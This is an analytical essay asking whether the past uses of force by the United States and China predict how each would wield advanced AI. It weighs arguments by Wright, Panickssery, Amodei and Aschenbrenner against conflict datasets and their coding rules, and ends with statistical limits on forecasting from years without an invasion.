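# Does Past Conflict Behavior Predict How States Would Use Advanced AI?

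## The argument that a state's war record shows how it would use advanced AI

Only the United States and China have companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) at or near the frontier. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, puts the American lead at several months at least. Many people in the field expect AI to shift the military balance between states. Some expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and think the state that controls it could dominate all others. No government has yet had such a technology, so people who argue about which country should reach it first appeal to how governments have behaved in the past.

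Some people who appeal to history point out that China has launched no invasion since 1979, while the United States has fought repeatedly. Others say that democracies can be trusted with more power, or that rising powers turn aggressive regardless of how they behaved before. Political scientists have collected data on each of these ideas for decades, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Judging the two states by their conduct abroad

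Robert Wright, an American journalist, made the comparison in February 2026 in his newsletter Nonzero. He was challenging a belief he finds across Silicon Valley, that the first country past some decisive AI threshold will dominate the rest, so the United States must accelerate to get there before China. Wright had usually objected that rushing is dangerous. This time he instead asked whether American dominance, once achieved, would be a good thing.

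Wright judges China and the United States by one rule, the United Nations Charter's ban on unprovoked cross-border attacks. He says China last broke it in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam and withdrew a month later. Since then, he says, the United States has broken it by invading Grenada (1983) and Panama (1989), bombing Serbia (1999), invading Iraq (2003), killing Iran's top military commander in an air strike in Iraq (2020), attacking Iran from the air (June 2025) and invading Venezuela (January 2026). He leaves out US actions in Libya and Syria because their illegality is arguable, and he treats economic pressure on Iran and Cuba as a separate matter. He then imagines an extraterrestrial who has watched the Earth for half a century and has to guess which of the two states would do more damage with a technology that gave it global hegemony. Wright doubts that China is the obvious answer.

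Wright does not claim that China would be the safer winner. He grants, for the sake of argument, that China's authoritarian system makes a Chinese lead worrying in a distinctive way, and he says that neither set of worries can be wholly dismissed. He wants talks with China and, in the long run, some degree of international governance.

His choice to count breaches of the Charter rather than uses of force also matters. His rule excludes the 1995 bombing of Bosnia because the UN Security Council had authorized it, and the same reasoning excludes the 1991 war against Iraq. A state that fought constantly with the Council's permission would have no breaches on its record. Still, the rule has some merit because a state with overwhelming power would need nobody's permission, so its willingness to act without permission is the relevant trait.

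Arjun Panickssery's blog post *China Derangement Syndrome*, written in January 2026 or later, goes further than Wright. Panickssery argues against the fear that a China with advanced AI would overthrow Western governments. He writes that China is not an aggressive nation. As far as he can tell, it has never attacked a country it does not border, and it has never tried to topple a foreign government covertly. He adds that China has one foreign military base and one mutual-defense treaty, pledges never to use nuclear weapons first, and has compromised on almost all its border disputes in central and southeast Asia, with India as the exception.

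Panickssery's case rests partly on motive. He adopts former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger's view that Americans see a duty to spread their values everywhere, while China considers its culture superior but does not seek converts. If that is right, a stronger China would have fewer reasons to remake distant countries, and weakness would not fully explain its past restraint.

Panickssery's rule covers only countries that China "does not border." China has fourteen land neighbors, so it could conquer a large part of Asia one neighbor at a time without breaking the rule. The post does not mention Taiwan, the most likely target of a Chinese war. Panickssery could fairly defend his narrow thesis by replying that a threat to Taiwan is not a threat to govern the United States, but that reply does not support his broader statement that China is not aggressive at all. His use of "never" about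 covert plots is also shaky, because a few lines later he says China has "almost no history" of backing coups.

### The case for an American lead

The best-known advocates of an American lead start somewhere else, with the kind of government each country has.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the most developed version of this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argues that autocracies have so far been limited by their need for people to carry out orders, since people will do only so much, and that AI would remove this limit. The four tools that worry him most are autonomous weapons, surveillance that reads and makes sense of all communications, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI advice on strategy. To decide whom to worry about, he looks for actors with the most access to AI, the most political power to begin with, or a history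 of repression. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) first and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of AI companies and other autocracies that own large data centers.

A history of war is not among those criteria. But in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei wrote that China's government "has behaved aggressively on the world stage" and would be far less restrained if it matched the United States in AI. He gave no examples of this aggression. His main argument in the essay is that China and the United States will both have very strong AI if China can buy millions of chips, but that otherwise the world will be unipolar for a time, with only the United States and its allies holding such systems. They may be able to make that lead last because AI helps to build better AI.

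Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar case in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He acknowledges that he does not know the CCP's intentions and that it might behave responsibly abroad even with superintelligence. Most of his reasons for distrusting it are domestic: the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, censorship, mass surveillance, and Xi Jinping's indefinite rule. Two concern foreign policy: the aim of taking Taiwan by force and the wish for a world order with China at its center. He concludes from these, and from the general history of dictators, that losing the race would put everything at risk.

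Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, states the position more briefly in *Winning the AI Race*, his written testimony to a US Senate committee in May 2025, which calls for steps to ensure that American-led AI with democratic values "prevails over an authoritarian one". Two months earlier, OpenAI had told the White House much the same and named the CCP as the builder of the authoritarian version. But in February 2026 Altman warned in New Delhi that concentrating AI power in a single country or company could pose global risks, according to Business Today's *OpenAI Chief Says Superintelligence Could Arrive By 2028, Urges Democratic AI Future* (2026).

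All three men, to some degree, describe AI development as a contest between states that one state must win, which critics call race framing. Anthropic has doubts about the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and Anthropic expects the contest to continue. The paper still calls for democracies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

Wright and Panickssery mostly discuss what the two states do to foreigners, while their opponents mostly discuss how those states are governed, so both sides can be right about their facts.

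### What the war-record argument has to assume

To get from a list of past wars to a forecast about AI, one needs four premises:

1. The war records of the two states really differ.
2. The difference reflects the states' dispositions.
3. Those dispositions would survive a large gain in power.
4. The main danger of advanced AI runs through force against other states.

Testing the first premise requires counting conflicts, and the count depends on what is included. Scholars often count militarized interstate disputes, cases in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, as coded by the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic effort to catalog conflict. A state that sends warships to a rival's coast as a warning may have begun such a dispute even if no one fires. Scholars also distinguish involvement in a dispute from initiation, which means being the first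 to threaten, display or use force. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, both states were involved and Iraq was the initiator. The usual unit of analysis is the dyad, a pair of states such as the United States and China; twenty states form 190 dyads. A state with worldwide commitments has active disagreements in many more dyads than a state that deals mainly with its neighbors, and this alone can raise its count. The starting year also affects the count. If it begins just after 1979, it leaves out China's war with Vietnam that year and its earlier fighting in Korea and with India.

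The second premise is that any difference between states' war records comes from disposition, meaning how likely a state is to use force when it has a tempting chance to. A government that invades one in four of the weak neighbors it could gain from invading has a stronger disposition to use force than one that invades one in twenty. The rival explanation is that some states have had more opportunities, meaning situations in which they could use force with a fair chance of gain and bearable losses. Grenada in 1983 was an opportunity for the United States because the island was small, close and unable to resist for long, but it would not have been one for a state without a navy.

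Suppose a strong state had forty opportunities to use force in forty years and took ten of them, while a weaker state had two and took neither. The strong state used force one time in four. If the weaker state had the same disposition, it would still have about a 56 percent chance (0.75 × 0.75) of letting both opportunities pass, so its clean record does not show that it is more peaceful.

Correcting for opportunity can go too far, however, because states create some of their own opportunities to use force. Panickssery counts more than 700 American bases abroad, which the United States chose to build and keep. When a government spends decades acquiring the means to intervene anywhere, the number of its opportunities is partly evidence of its disposition. China grew rich and powerful during its decades without a major war, so its restraint may simply have served its interests. If so, that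 restraint gives little information about what the same government would do once force served those interests better.

One possible objection is that recent American attacks reflect one president's disposition rather than the country's. Wright anticipates this and answers that the United States had a long history of illegal cross-border attacks before Donald Trump's presidency, even if Trump shows signs of increasing their pace. That is a reasonable answer for the past, but it leaves open whether the leaders in power when advanced AI arrives, in either country, will resemble their predecessors.

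The third premise concerns AI. Aschenbrenner and Amodei describe something close to what AI writers call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. In Aschenbrenner's example, better sensors find a rival's submarines and missile launchers, and swarms of tiny drones sabotage its nuclear forces before it can fire. A country that nobody could safely attack could then be disarmed almost without casualties. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology destroyed the Iraqi army in a ground war of a hundred hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. Amodei is less sure about nuclear weapons, and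 says only that one cannot be confident the nuclear deterrent would hold.

No state has ever had an advantage on that scale over every other state at once, so we can only guess whether a disposition formed under ordinary constraints would survive it. A reader who commented on Panickssery's post thought that a China with a monopoly on superintelligence would "obviously" take over the world, since doing so would be easy, require few resources and almost certainly succeed. On this view, a large enough opportunity outweighs any disposition, so the past record of the United States would matter as little as China's. Panickssery added a milder version of this argument to his post, in which an observer in 1895 is wrongly reassured by America's small army. But great power could also make fighting less necessary, because other states would give way sooner. A government with settled reasons for staying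 out of distant quarrels might then continue to do so.

The fourth premise gets the least attention, and it seems to me the most vulnerable.

Two of Amodei's four tools, surveillance and propaganda, don't require war. He thinks a state might be able to take over another country with those two alone, so gradually that there would never be a clear moment for a nuclear response. A list of invasions is very weak evidence of a government's willingness to do that.

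### The parallel premises on the other side

The argument from political systems needs premises of the same shape, though its advocates seldom spell them out.

| Step | Argument from war records | Argument from political systems |
|---|---|---|
| The difference | One state has attacked others more often | One state is a democracy and the other is not |
| What lies behind it | A disposition to use force | Restraints on rulers that also protect outsiders |
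| After a large gain in power | The disposition persists | The restraints hold |
| The main danger | Force against other states | Rule that people cannot escape or remove |

Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that democracies limit government power more than China does. Panickssery says that China has no independent judiciary and that the CCP rejects limited government. But this difference matters for advanced AI only if it lasts until the technology arrives, and Amodei says that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding.

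It is harder to infer a state's conduct abroad from how it rules at home. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei, calls his argument strange because he concedes that the Chinese people are the likeliest victims of the CCP's AI. How a government treats its own citizens does not establish how it would treat anyone else's. Amodei's partial answer is that permanent repression of a vast population would be terrible even if it stopped at the border. But this changes the purpose of an American lead, which would help people inside China only if the United States kept the technology from their government or used its own advantage to change how that government behaves.

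Much of the doubt about whether democratic restraints would hold comes from the advocates themselves. Aschenbrenner writes that anyone would find it difficult to resist the temptation to use such power. Amodei points out that AI tools need very few people to operate them, so a democratic government could bypass officials and soldiers who would otherwise refuse. He wants a ban on domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and oversight that keeps a drone army out of the hands of a few people. Unlike a bare count of wars, the argument from political systems has a mechanism behind it, in the form of elections, courts and officials who refuse, but on Amodei's account AI weakens part of that mechanism.

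### The outcomes people fear

People who fear a rival's lead in AI fear different outcomes. Panickssery finds that the statements he quotes mix three threats: China takes over the American government, much of the world adopts China's model out of respect for its wealth and prestige, or China becomes too strong for the United States to overthrow. Sorting the outcomes by what the winning state does, and to whom, is more useful for weighing evidence.

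Conquest is the use of force to take another state's territory or to govern it. Amodei compares a war between a country with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. A state's past invasions are more direct evidence of whether it would use AI for conquest than of any other feared use, though all the doubts about opportunity still apply.

Coercion short of war includes threats, blockades, sanctions and cyberattacks. A state with a decisive strategic advantage might rarely have to fight, because others would yield first. Data on militarized disputes include threats of force but omit most economic and digital pressure. Wright's remarks on Cuba and Iran concern coercion short of war. So does Anthropic's worry that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the CCP could have used it to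 penetrate American infrastructure.

Conflict datasets don't record exports of surveillance technology, because the government receiving it is a willing customer and no state attacks another. Anthropic says that Chinese technology has already helped autocrats elsewhere to stifle dissent. A country could have no record of attacking other states while equipping police states on several continents.

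Permanent domestic repression involves no foreign state, so the relevant history is how governments have treated their own people. China's record on this is the core of the case against it. Aschenbrenner notes that coups and rebellions ended past dictatorships, and he fears that obedient robotic police and soldiers would prevent them in future. Amodei adds that a balance of power would not stop this, because several rival powers could each repress their own populations indefinitely, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

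Advocates of an American lead discuss the fear of forced regime change by the winner least. Panickssery reads Amodei as pointing towards it, but in the passage he quotes, Amodei says only that AI could make autocracies extremely hard to overthrow. Amodei comes closer elsewhere in the essay, where he wants democracies' intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside" and imagines a democratic coalition strong enough to contain autocracies and limit their abuses of AI. Anders Corr (2025), in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, gave Amodei's earlier proposals a gentler reading, as a peaceful strategy in which a democratic lead deters aggression, AI breaks through censorship, and the Chinese people then bring about reform themselves. A government in Beijing might not see much difference between that strategy and forced regime change. It could also point to Wright's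 list, in which the American invasions of Grenada, Panama and Iraq each ended with a new government.

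## What the counts of American and Chinese uses of force show

Wright's list of American attacks and Panickssery's claims about what China has "never" done each depend on the writer's choice of examples. Political scientists have tried to avoid this problem by defining what counts as a case and then searching two centuries of history for every case that fits. The United States has more cases than China on most of the resulting counts, but the gap varies widely with the measure and the starting year, and China's record is worse on a few measures.

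### How researchers build the lists

Much conflict research uses the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, which covers 1816 to 2014. The dataset includes a case only if the force or threat explicitly targets another state's government, forces, property or territory. Coders start with single incidents, such as one patrol firing on another, and group related incidents into a dispute. They then rate the dispute by its most hostile action, where 1 is no militarized response, 2 is a threat, 3 is a display of force such as sending warships, 4 is a use of force and 5 is war.

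The Correlates of War Project's *COW War Data, 1816–2007* has separate lists for wars between states, wars between a state and an armed group abroad, wars within a state, and wars with no state on either side. The *Inter-State Wars Codebook* (2023) counts fighting between states as a war once it kills 1,000 combatants within twelve months. If one state drops out and its opponent goes on fighting an armed group, coders end the inter-state war and record the remaining fighting as a different type of war. The inter-state war in Iraq in 2003 therefore lasted about six weeks, and the years of fighting against insurgents are listed separately. Afghanistan after 2001 is treated similarly. A count of inter-state wars alone leaves out most of the fighting that Americans remember from both countries.

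The political scientists Douglas Gibler and Steven Miller set out to correct the dispute data and ended up publishing a replacement, described in *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation Dataset, 1816-2014* (2024). Their dataset covers the same years and keeps the same basic idea, but they call the cases confrontations. Williams explains in *The Data*, his course text for students of international relations, that the main difference in design is how the datasets treat a dispute that turns into a war. The older dataset stops following the dispute at that point. Gibler and Miller keep it in and record a minimum and a maximum number of military deaths, so that researchers can set their own threshold for war.

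The third collection covers only the United States. *Introducing the Military Intervention Project* (Kushi and Toft 2023) counts almost 400 American interventions between 1776 and 2019, about twice as many cases as the dispute data contain. Half of them have occurred since 1950. The project drew on more sources and combined several definitions of intervention. It counts threats as well as deployments, so not all of the interventions were attacks. Monica Duffy Toft told Tufts Now, her university's news service, that over its whole history the United States has displayed force more often than it has used it.

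Published totals of American interventions differ slightly. Tufts Now gives 393, while Responsible Statecraft's *post-9/11 era one of the most militarily aggressive in US history* gives 392, based on what it calls a newly refined version of the data. The regional figures differ more, possibly because the sources define the regions differently. Tufts Now reports 77 interventions in the Middle East and North Africa, while Responsible Statecraft puts the region's share at 14 percent, or about 55. The larger problem for a comparison with China is that Kushi and Toft's dataset has no Chinese counterpart. Comparing 392 American interventions with a handful of Chinese wars sets a count that includes naval visits meant as warnings against one that includes only conflicts with at least a thousand deaths.

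### Who started a dispute, and who made the mistakes

Both dispute datasets treat the state that takes the first militarized action as the initiator and put it on Side A. Its target goes on Side B, and states that join later go on the side they help. Coders do not consider whether the initiator had a good reason to act. If India marched troops up to a disputed border as a warning and China then opened fire, India would be on Side A.

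The order of events can't identify the initiator when two patrols meet and nobody can establish who fired first. Gibler and Miller's *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* (2023) calls this a clash, to distinguish it from an attack. When a confrontation began with a clash, the codebook puts the state with the lower country number on Side A. The United States is number 2, the lowest in the system, so it is always on Side A in these cases. China is number 710, which is lower than the numbers for Taiwan, India, Japan and Vietnam but higher than Russia's. A researcher who mistakenly read "Side A" as "initiator" would blame the United States for every confrontation it was in that began with a clash. They would also blame China for those with most of its Asian neighbors, but not for those with Russia.

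The rule also leaves out some of what defenders do. In an example from the codebook, one state ambushes another and the victim fights back with deadly force. Coders record an attack by the first state and no militarized action by the second. If historians could not tell who ambushed whom, coders would record a clash for both states. Nearly identical fights can therefore be coded differently depending on how good the archives are.

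Gibler and Miller object to much more in the older dataset than such rules. Using the project's own estimates, they calculate that it contains at least 2,588 dispute-level errors and 5,913 participant-level errors. They say that after nine years of correspondence, the project accepts that its data from before 2002 are full of mistakes but has neither the resources nor the inclination to fix them. They also say that nineteen cases have no surviving source. Other cases count the same events twice. For example, the German attack on Belgium in 1940 appears both as a dispute between two states and as part of the Second World War.

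The Correlates of War Project describes its earlier corrections in milder terms. By 2007 its staff had investigated reports about nearly 150 disputes and changed 74 of them. They said the remaining complaints typically came from people who had misread the coding rules. Williams finds Gibler and Miller more convincing, largely because the other side conceded the errors, though he says he has not checked either dataset. The critics' codebook also contains an error, assigning dispute number 3702 to Belgium on one page and to the Netherlands on another.

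The lists of wars have similar problems. Reiter, Stam and Horowitz (2016), in *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, checked the project's 95 inter-state wars against the project's own criteria. They found that more than 30 percent needed a basic revision to whether the war happened, who took part, who initiated it or how it ended. Because each country has so few wars on the list, recoding two or three can change whether the United States or China ranks higher.

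### What Johnston found about China

In *China's Militarized Interstate Dispute Behaviour 1949–1992* (1998), the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston used the dispute data to compare the People's Republic with the other major powers. The article appeared after Chinese military exercises in the Taiwan Strait in 1995 and 1996 had alarmed the region. Johnston also tested a common belief, which he found in both Western scholarship and Chinese official writing, that China has a tradition of using force in limited and mainly defensive ways.

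Over the whole period, China was involved in disputes more often than any major power except the United States. Johnston's measure counts involvement regardless of which state started the dispute, and he warned that it "does not equal 'aggressiveness'", a caveat that people who cite the ranking tend to omit. The ranking therefore does not show that the United States was the most aggressive great power of the Cold War, or that China was the second most aggressive.

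Johnston next compared how violent each state's disputes became. China's average hostility rating was above the mean for the major powers, and that of the United States was below it. A gap as large as China's would arise by chance only about 1.2 percent of the time. He then calculated a finer score by multiplying the hostility level by a code from 1 to 21 for the type of action. A threat to blockade scores 4 on this scale, and the most extreme kind of war scores 105. China was again above average and the United States below, both by margins unlikely to be due to chance.

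This is the strongest evidence in the counts against the picture of a restrained China, but it has two weaknesses. First, the ratings are more like labels than quantities. Johnston knew this but saw little danger in averaging them, since the levels do rise with violence. Gibler and Miller warn researchers not to treat the levels as an ordered scale at all. Second, many small moves lower a state's average. Suppose one state sends warships to foreign coasts ten times (level 3) and fights one enormous war (level 5), while another fires on its neighbors twice (level 4). The first state averages about 3.2 and the second averages 4, although the first has killed far more people. The American habit of displaying force, which Toft describes, would lower the American average in the same way.

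Johnston found that territory was the clearest cause of China's uses of force. He tracked how many of China's borders lacked a treaty and found that China was more likely to use force, and to use a lot of it, when territory was at stake. The Correlates of War coders had classed a small group of disputes, most of them with Taiwan in the mid-1960s, as concerning the other side's regime. Johnston noted that the Taiwan cases could plausibly be recoded as territorial, since China would not have fought the island's government if it had not claimed the island. In *Power Shifts and Escalation*, Taylor Fravel, a specialist on China's borders, cites Johnston's article for this link between territory and Chinese conflict. Johnston also found that China used more force when it wanted more status than others granted it. China's dispute behavior also changed when military spending made up a larger part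 of its national power. That measure accounted for about a quarter of the variation, while the equivalent measure for the United States was not significant.

If China fights over territory, the border treaties it has signed since the 1950s help explain why it has fought less. Those treaties do not cover Taiwan or the South China Sea, where China has not settled its claims.

The numbers fall sharply at the end of Johnston's period. From 1990 to 1993 China averaged 0.3 disputes a year, the lowest among the major powers and India, while France averaged 2 and the United States 2.6. Johnston advised against reading much into this because China had only three disputes in the decade to that point. Three disputes in four years would average 0.75 a year, so the two figures must cover different disputes or different years. China is lowest on either figure. The missile tests and exercises near Taiwan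 that prompted his article came two years after this period ended.

All of these findings use the older dispute data, from the decades Gibler and Miller trust least. Johnston assumed that coding errors were random and would cancel out, which was reasonable in 1998, when the dataset held 2,042 disputes and nobody had published a list of its mistakes. His ranking of the United States first and China second is probably safe, because the totals are large and far enough apart that many errors would not change the order. Someone still needs to repeat the analysis of hostility on the corrected data.

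### The two records side by side

The table includes the inter-state wars in which the Correlates of War Project lists the United States or China as a participant. For the United States, these are Korea, Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia, the 1991 Gulf War, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. For China, they are Korea, the two fights over Taiwan's offshore islands in 1954–55 and 1958, the 1962 war with India, and two wars with Vietnam.

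| Measure | Period | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-state wars | 1949–2007 | 8 | 6 | Correlates of War Project |
| Inter-state wars | 1949–1979 | 4 | 5 | Correlates of War Project |
| Inter-state wars | 1980–2007 | 4 | 1 | Correlates of War Project |
| Confrontations, on either side | 1816–2014 | 269 | 184 (first in 1862) | Gibler and Miller |
| Years with a confrontation | 1816–2014 | 144 | 118 (first in 1862) | Gibler and Miller |
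| Disputes per year, on either side | 1990–1993 | 2.6 | 0.3 | Johnston |
| Disputes initiated | 1816–2014 | No total in the published summaries | No total in the published summaries | Gibler and Miller |
| Enemy soldiers killed in one war | 1991 (US), 1979 (China) | 20,000–50,000 Iraqis, with allies | 8,000–30,000 Vietnamese | Aschenbrenner (US); published estimates (China) |
| Interventions, including threats | 1776–2019 | 392 or 393 | No equivalent count | Kushi and Toft |

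The confrontation totals come from Gibler and Miller's (2023) *Summary Statistics of the Militarized Interstate Participant (MIP) Data Set*, which ranks the United States first among all states and China fourth, behind Russia and Britain. But the Correlates of War Project's list of states includes the United States from 1816 and China only from 1860, so the United States had more years in which to accumulate confrontations. China was in at least one confrontation in a slightly larger share of its years on the list, about 76 percent compared with about 72 percent for the United States. The United States still had more confrontations per year, about 1.35 compared with about 1.19 for China.

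Much of China's total predates the present government, and in many of those cases China was the victim. *Steps to War Assignment and Instructions*, Miller's exercise for his students, lists Japan on Side A for both the invasion of Manchuria in 1931 and the full-scale war that began in 1937. According to *Summary Statistics of the Militarized Interstate Confrontation Truly Dyadic, Dyad-Year (MIC-TDD) Data* (Gibler and Miller, 2023), China has accumulated 56 confrontation-years with Japan, more than with any other state. It has the next most with the United States, at 51, and these count once in each state's record. A bare count of involvement since 1862 therefore includes events such as the Japanese occupation of Nanjing, which is not evidence of how Xi Jinping would use a military advantage.

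Counting incidents is no better. Of the ten highest counts of incidents between two states in a single year, three are for China in the Korean War, twice against Britain and once against Canada, and one involves the United States, in Vietnam in 1964. American troops fought the Chinese in Korea on a far larger scale than British or Canadian troops did, so the ranking must partly reflect how finely the surviving records separate one engagement from the next.

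The choice of starting year affects the count of wars most. In the thirty years to the end of 1979, the People's Republic of China fought five inter-state wars and the United States fought four. Since 1980, China has fought one and the United States four. The United States and its allies opened the fighting between states in three of those four, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Iraq began the other by invading Kuwait. Counts of inter-state wars also leave out attacks by non-state groups, such as the September 2001 attacks that led to the war in Afghanistan.

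The single Chinese war after 1979 is a second war with Vietnam, which the Correlates of War Project dates from 6 January to 6 February 1987, with 1,800 Chinese and 2,000 Vietnamese battle deaths. The two armies had been shelling and raiding each other along the border for years. The casualty figures look high, since another estimate puts Chinese deaths at 2,050 for the whole of 1985 to 1989. The fighting would not qualify as a war if the two sides together lost fewer than 1,000 soldiers in every twelve-month period. Wright's claim that China last invaded a country in 1979 is consistent with this record, because border fighting of this kind is not an invasion. The looser claim that China has fought no war since 1979 is false according to the most widely used list of wars. In March 1988 Chinese forces also killed more than sixty Vietnamese in a fight over a reef in the Spratly Islands, which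 was too small to count as a war under any definition.

Deaths are harder to compare than wars because coders record the deaths each state suffered, not the deaths it caused. In a war between two states, the deaths one side caused can be taken from the other side's losses. When several states fight on the same side, the Correlates of War Project says it is often impossible to divide the deaths they caused among them. Death counts are uncertain even for the 1979 war between China and Vietnam. The project counts 13,000 Chinese and 8,000 Vietnamese battle deaths, while another estimate is 26,000 Chinese and 30,000 Vietnamese. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's entry *China – Vietnam (North Vietnam)* reports that 75,000 Chinese troops invaded and cites claims that more than 50,000 soldiers died in total.

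Still, the general ranking by deaths is clear. American-led forces killed several hundred thousand enemy soldiers in Korea and Vietnam, and Chinese forces have not killed nearly as many in any war since Korea. Including civilian deaths, which battle-death counts omit, would raise the American total further, because Vietnam and Iraq were long wars fought largely among the population.

### The uses of force since the data end

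The dispute and confrontation datasets end in 2014 and Kushi and Toft's ends in 2019, so none of the three covers the events that prompted Wright's article. Including those events would widen the gap.

In June 2025, during Israel's twelve-day war with Iran, American bombers and submarine-launched missiles struck three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar the next day, and a ceasefire followed. On 3 January 2026, American forces attacked targets in and around Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, kept most of his government in place and reached an agreement with the United States over Venezuela's oil. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a much larger air war against Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated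 against Israel and against Gulf states that host American bases, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz nearly stopped. A ceasefire took effect in April.

The June 2025 strikes and the raid on Caracas would count as US uses of force under the dispute rules. The 2026 war probably passes the threshold of 1,000 battle deaths, which would make it the first inter-state war the United States has started since 2003. Under Wright's stricter test, the war would also count as a breach of the UN Charter, adding to the list he had published weeks earlier.

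China's recent conduct has been less violent and more continuous. Its worst fight of the past decade was with India in June 2020, when soldiers fighting with clubs and stones in the Galwan valley killed twenty Indians and, by China's count, four Chinese. The two governments agreed on new patrolling arrangements in October 2024. In the South China Sea, Chinese coast guards armed with knives and axes boarded Philippine navy boats at Second Thomas Shoal in June 2024, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. In August 2025, a Chinese destroyer accidentally hit a Chinese coast guard ship while both were chasing a Philippine vessel near Scarborough Shoal. China also held large exercises around Taiwan in April and December 2025, and fired live rockets into the surrounding waters during the second.

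A count of disputes can understate this kind of pressure, because years of incidents may count as one dispute while a few brief attacks count as several. Gibler and Miller treat the hostilities between Israel and Lebanon from 1993 to 2014 as one confrontation because the incidents never stopped for long enough to separate them, even though there were 144 in 1997 alone. By the same method, years of Chinese flights and exercises around Taiwan could count as a single case. The American attacks on Iran and Venezuela would probably count as several, because they were brief and months apart.

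### Pressure that the counts leave out

Much of what China does at sea is a borderline case under the definitions. When a coast guard seizes a foreign fishing boat, it acts against a private citizen, not a state. The Correlates of War Project includes the seizure if the fisherman's government protests. Gibler and Little argue in *Heterogeneity in the Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs), 1816-2001* that these cases have different causes from confrontations between states and bias most analyses that include both. Gibler and Miller therefore moved them to a separate file. The University of Alabama's *Data User Agreement* page, where the data can be downloaded, gives the reason that no militarized action took place.

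Excluding these cases makes sense for a study of how wars begin, but it makes the data less useful for judging how a strong state treats weak ones, because it leaves out the form of coercion that China uses most against Southeast Asian fishermen. Keeping the cases would introduce a different bias, since a government that depends on Chinese trade may stay quiet when the coast guard takes its citizens' boats, and the incident then goes unrecorded. The same rule affects the American record. From September 2025, American forces killed more than a hundred private citizens on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the US government said were carrying drugs.

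The dispute data also leave out covert action, because they count only force that a state directs openly at another. They therefore exclude the CIA's part in the coups in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. Kushi and Toft do include confirmed covert operations, but Sidita Kushi told Responsible Statecraft that official secrecy makes their total since 2001 an undercount. The magazine cites a secret American program that uses foreign troops as proxies, known as 127e after its legal authority. The program's operations in Somalia and Yemen overlap with interventions already on the list, but those in Egypt and Lebanon may be missing from it.

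China has also intervened covertly. In the 1960s and 1970s it armed or trained communist rebels in Burma, Thailand and Malaya, and it later supplied the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. Panickssery's remark that China has almost no history of backing coups is therefore too generous if insurgencies are included. Historians know much more about American operations because the United States has declassified many of its files and holds congressional inquiries, while Chinese archives are mostly closed. Any count of covert action will therefore make the more open state look worse, by an amount nobody can estimate.

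The counts include economic pressure only when a navy enforces it. A blockade is a use of force in both dispute datasets, so President Trump's December 2025 order to stop sanctioned oil tankers from entering or leaving Venezuela should count, but the financial sanctions that had already cut the country's oil sales for years do not. The United States uses such sanctions far more widely than China does, because so much of the world's trade passes through dollars and American banks. China's economic pressure is usually narrower and often unannounced. In 2021, for example, Lithuanian goods stopped clearing Chinese customs after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name.

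These datasets count disputes between states, so China's totals exclude repression at home, such as the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989, the mass detention of Uyghurs and the surveillance that supports it. The totals also depend on which territories are classed as states. The Correlates of War Project counts Taiwan as a state from 1949, so it lists Chinese attacks on Taiwan's offshore islands as two inter-state wars. It does not count Tibet as a state, so its inter-state list omits China's conquest of Tibet in 1950 and 1951, although Tibet is the largest territory that China or the United States has taken by force since the Second World War.

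## How much a record of past wars can predict

People who point out that China has invaded nobody since 1979 usually mean it as a forecast. Even if their count is right, they still have to infer how likely something is to happen next from how often it has happened. Two short calculations show how much that inference depends on facts that a list of wars leaves out.

### Forty-six years without an invasion

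China launched no invasion from 1980 to 2025, but its chance of invading someone is still not zero, just as a surgeon who has lost none of 46 patients could still lose the next one. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule for surgeons in that position. If an event has happened in none of n cases, and n is more than 30, the highest probability consistent with that at 95 percent confidence is about 3/n.

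For China that gives 3/46, or about 0.065 a year. The rule approximates the highest yearly chance of an invasion, p, at which 46 years without one would not be surprising. The chance of 46 such years in a row is (1 − p)^46, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.063. A state with a rate of 0.065 would invade someone about every fifteen years, and would have a roughly even chance of doing so in any given decade. This rate is the top of the range, not the most likely value, but 46 years without an invasion are not enough to rule it out.

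The rule assumes independent trials, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, but years of peace are not independent. A government that puts economic growth first one year will probably do so the next, so 46 years of peace contain less information than 46 independent trials, and the real upper limit is higher than 0.065.

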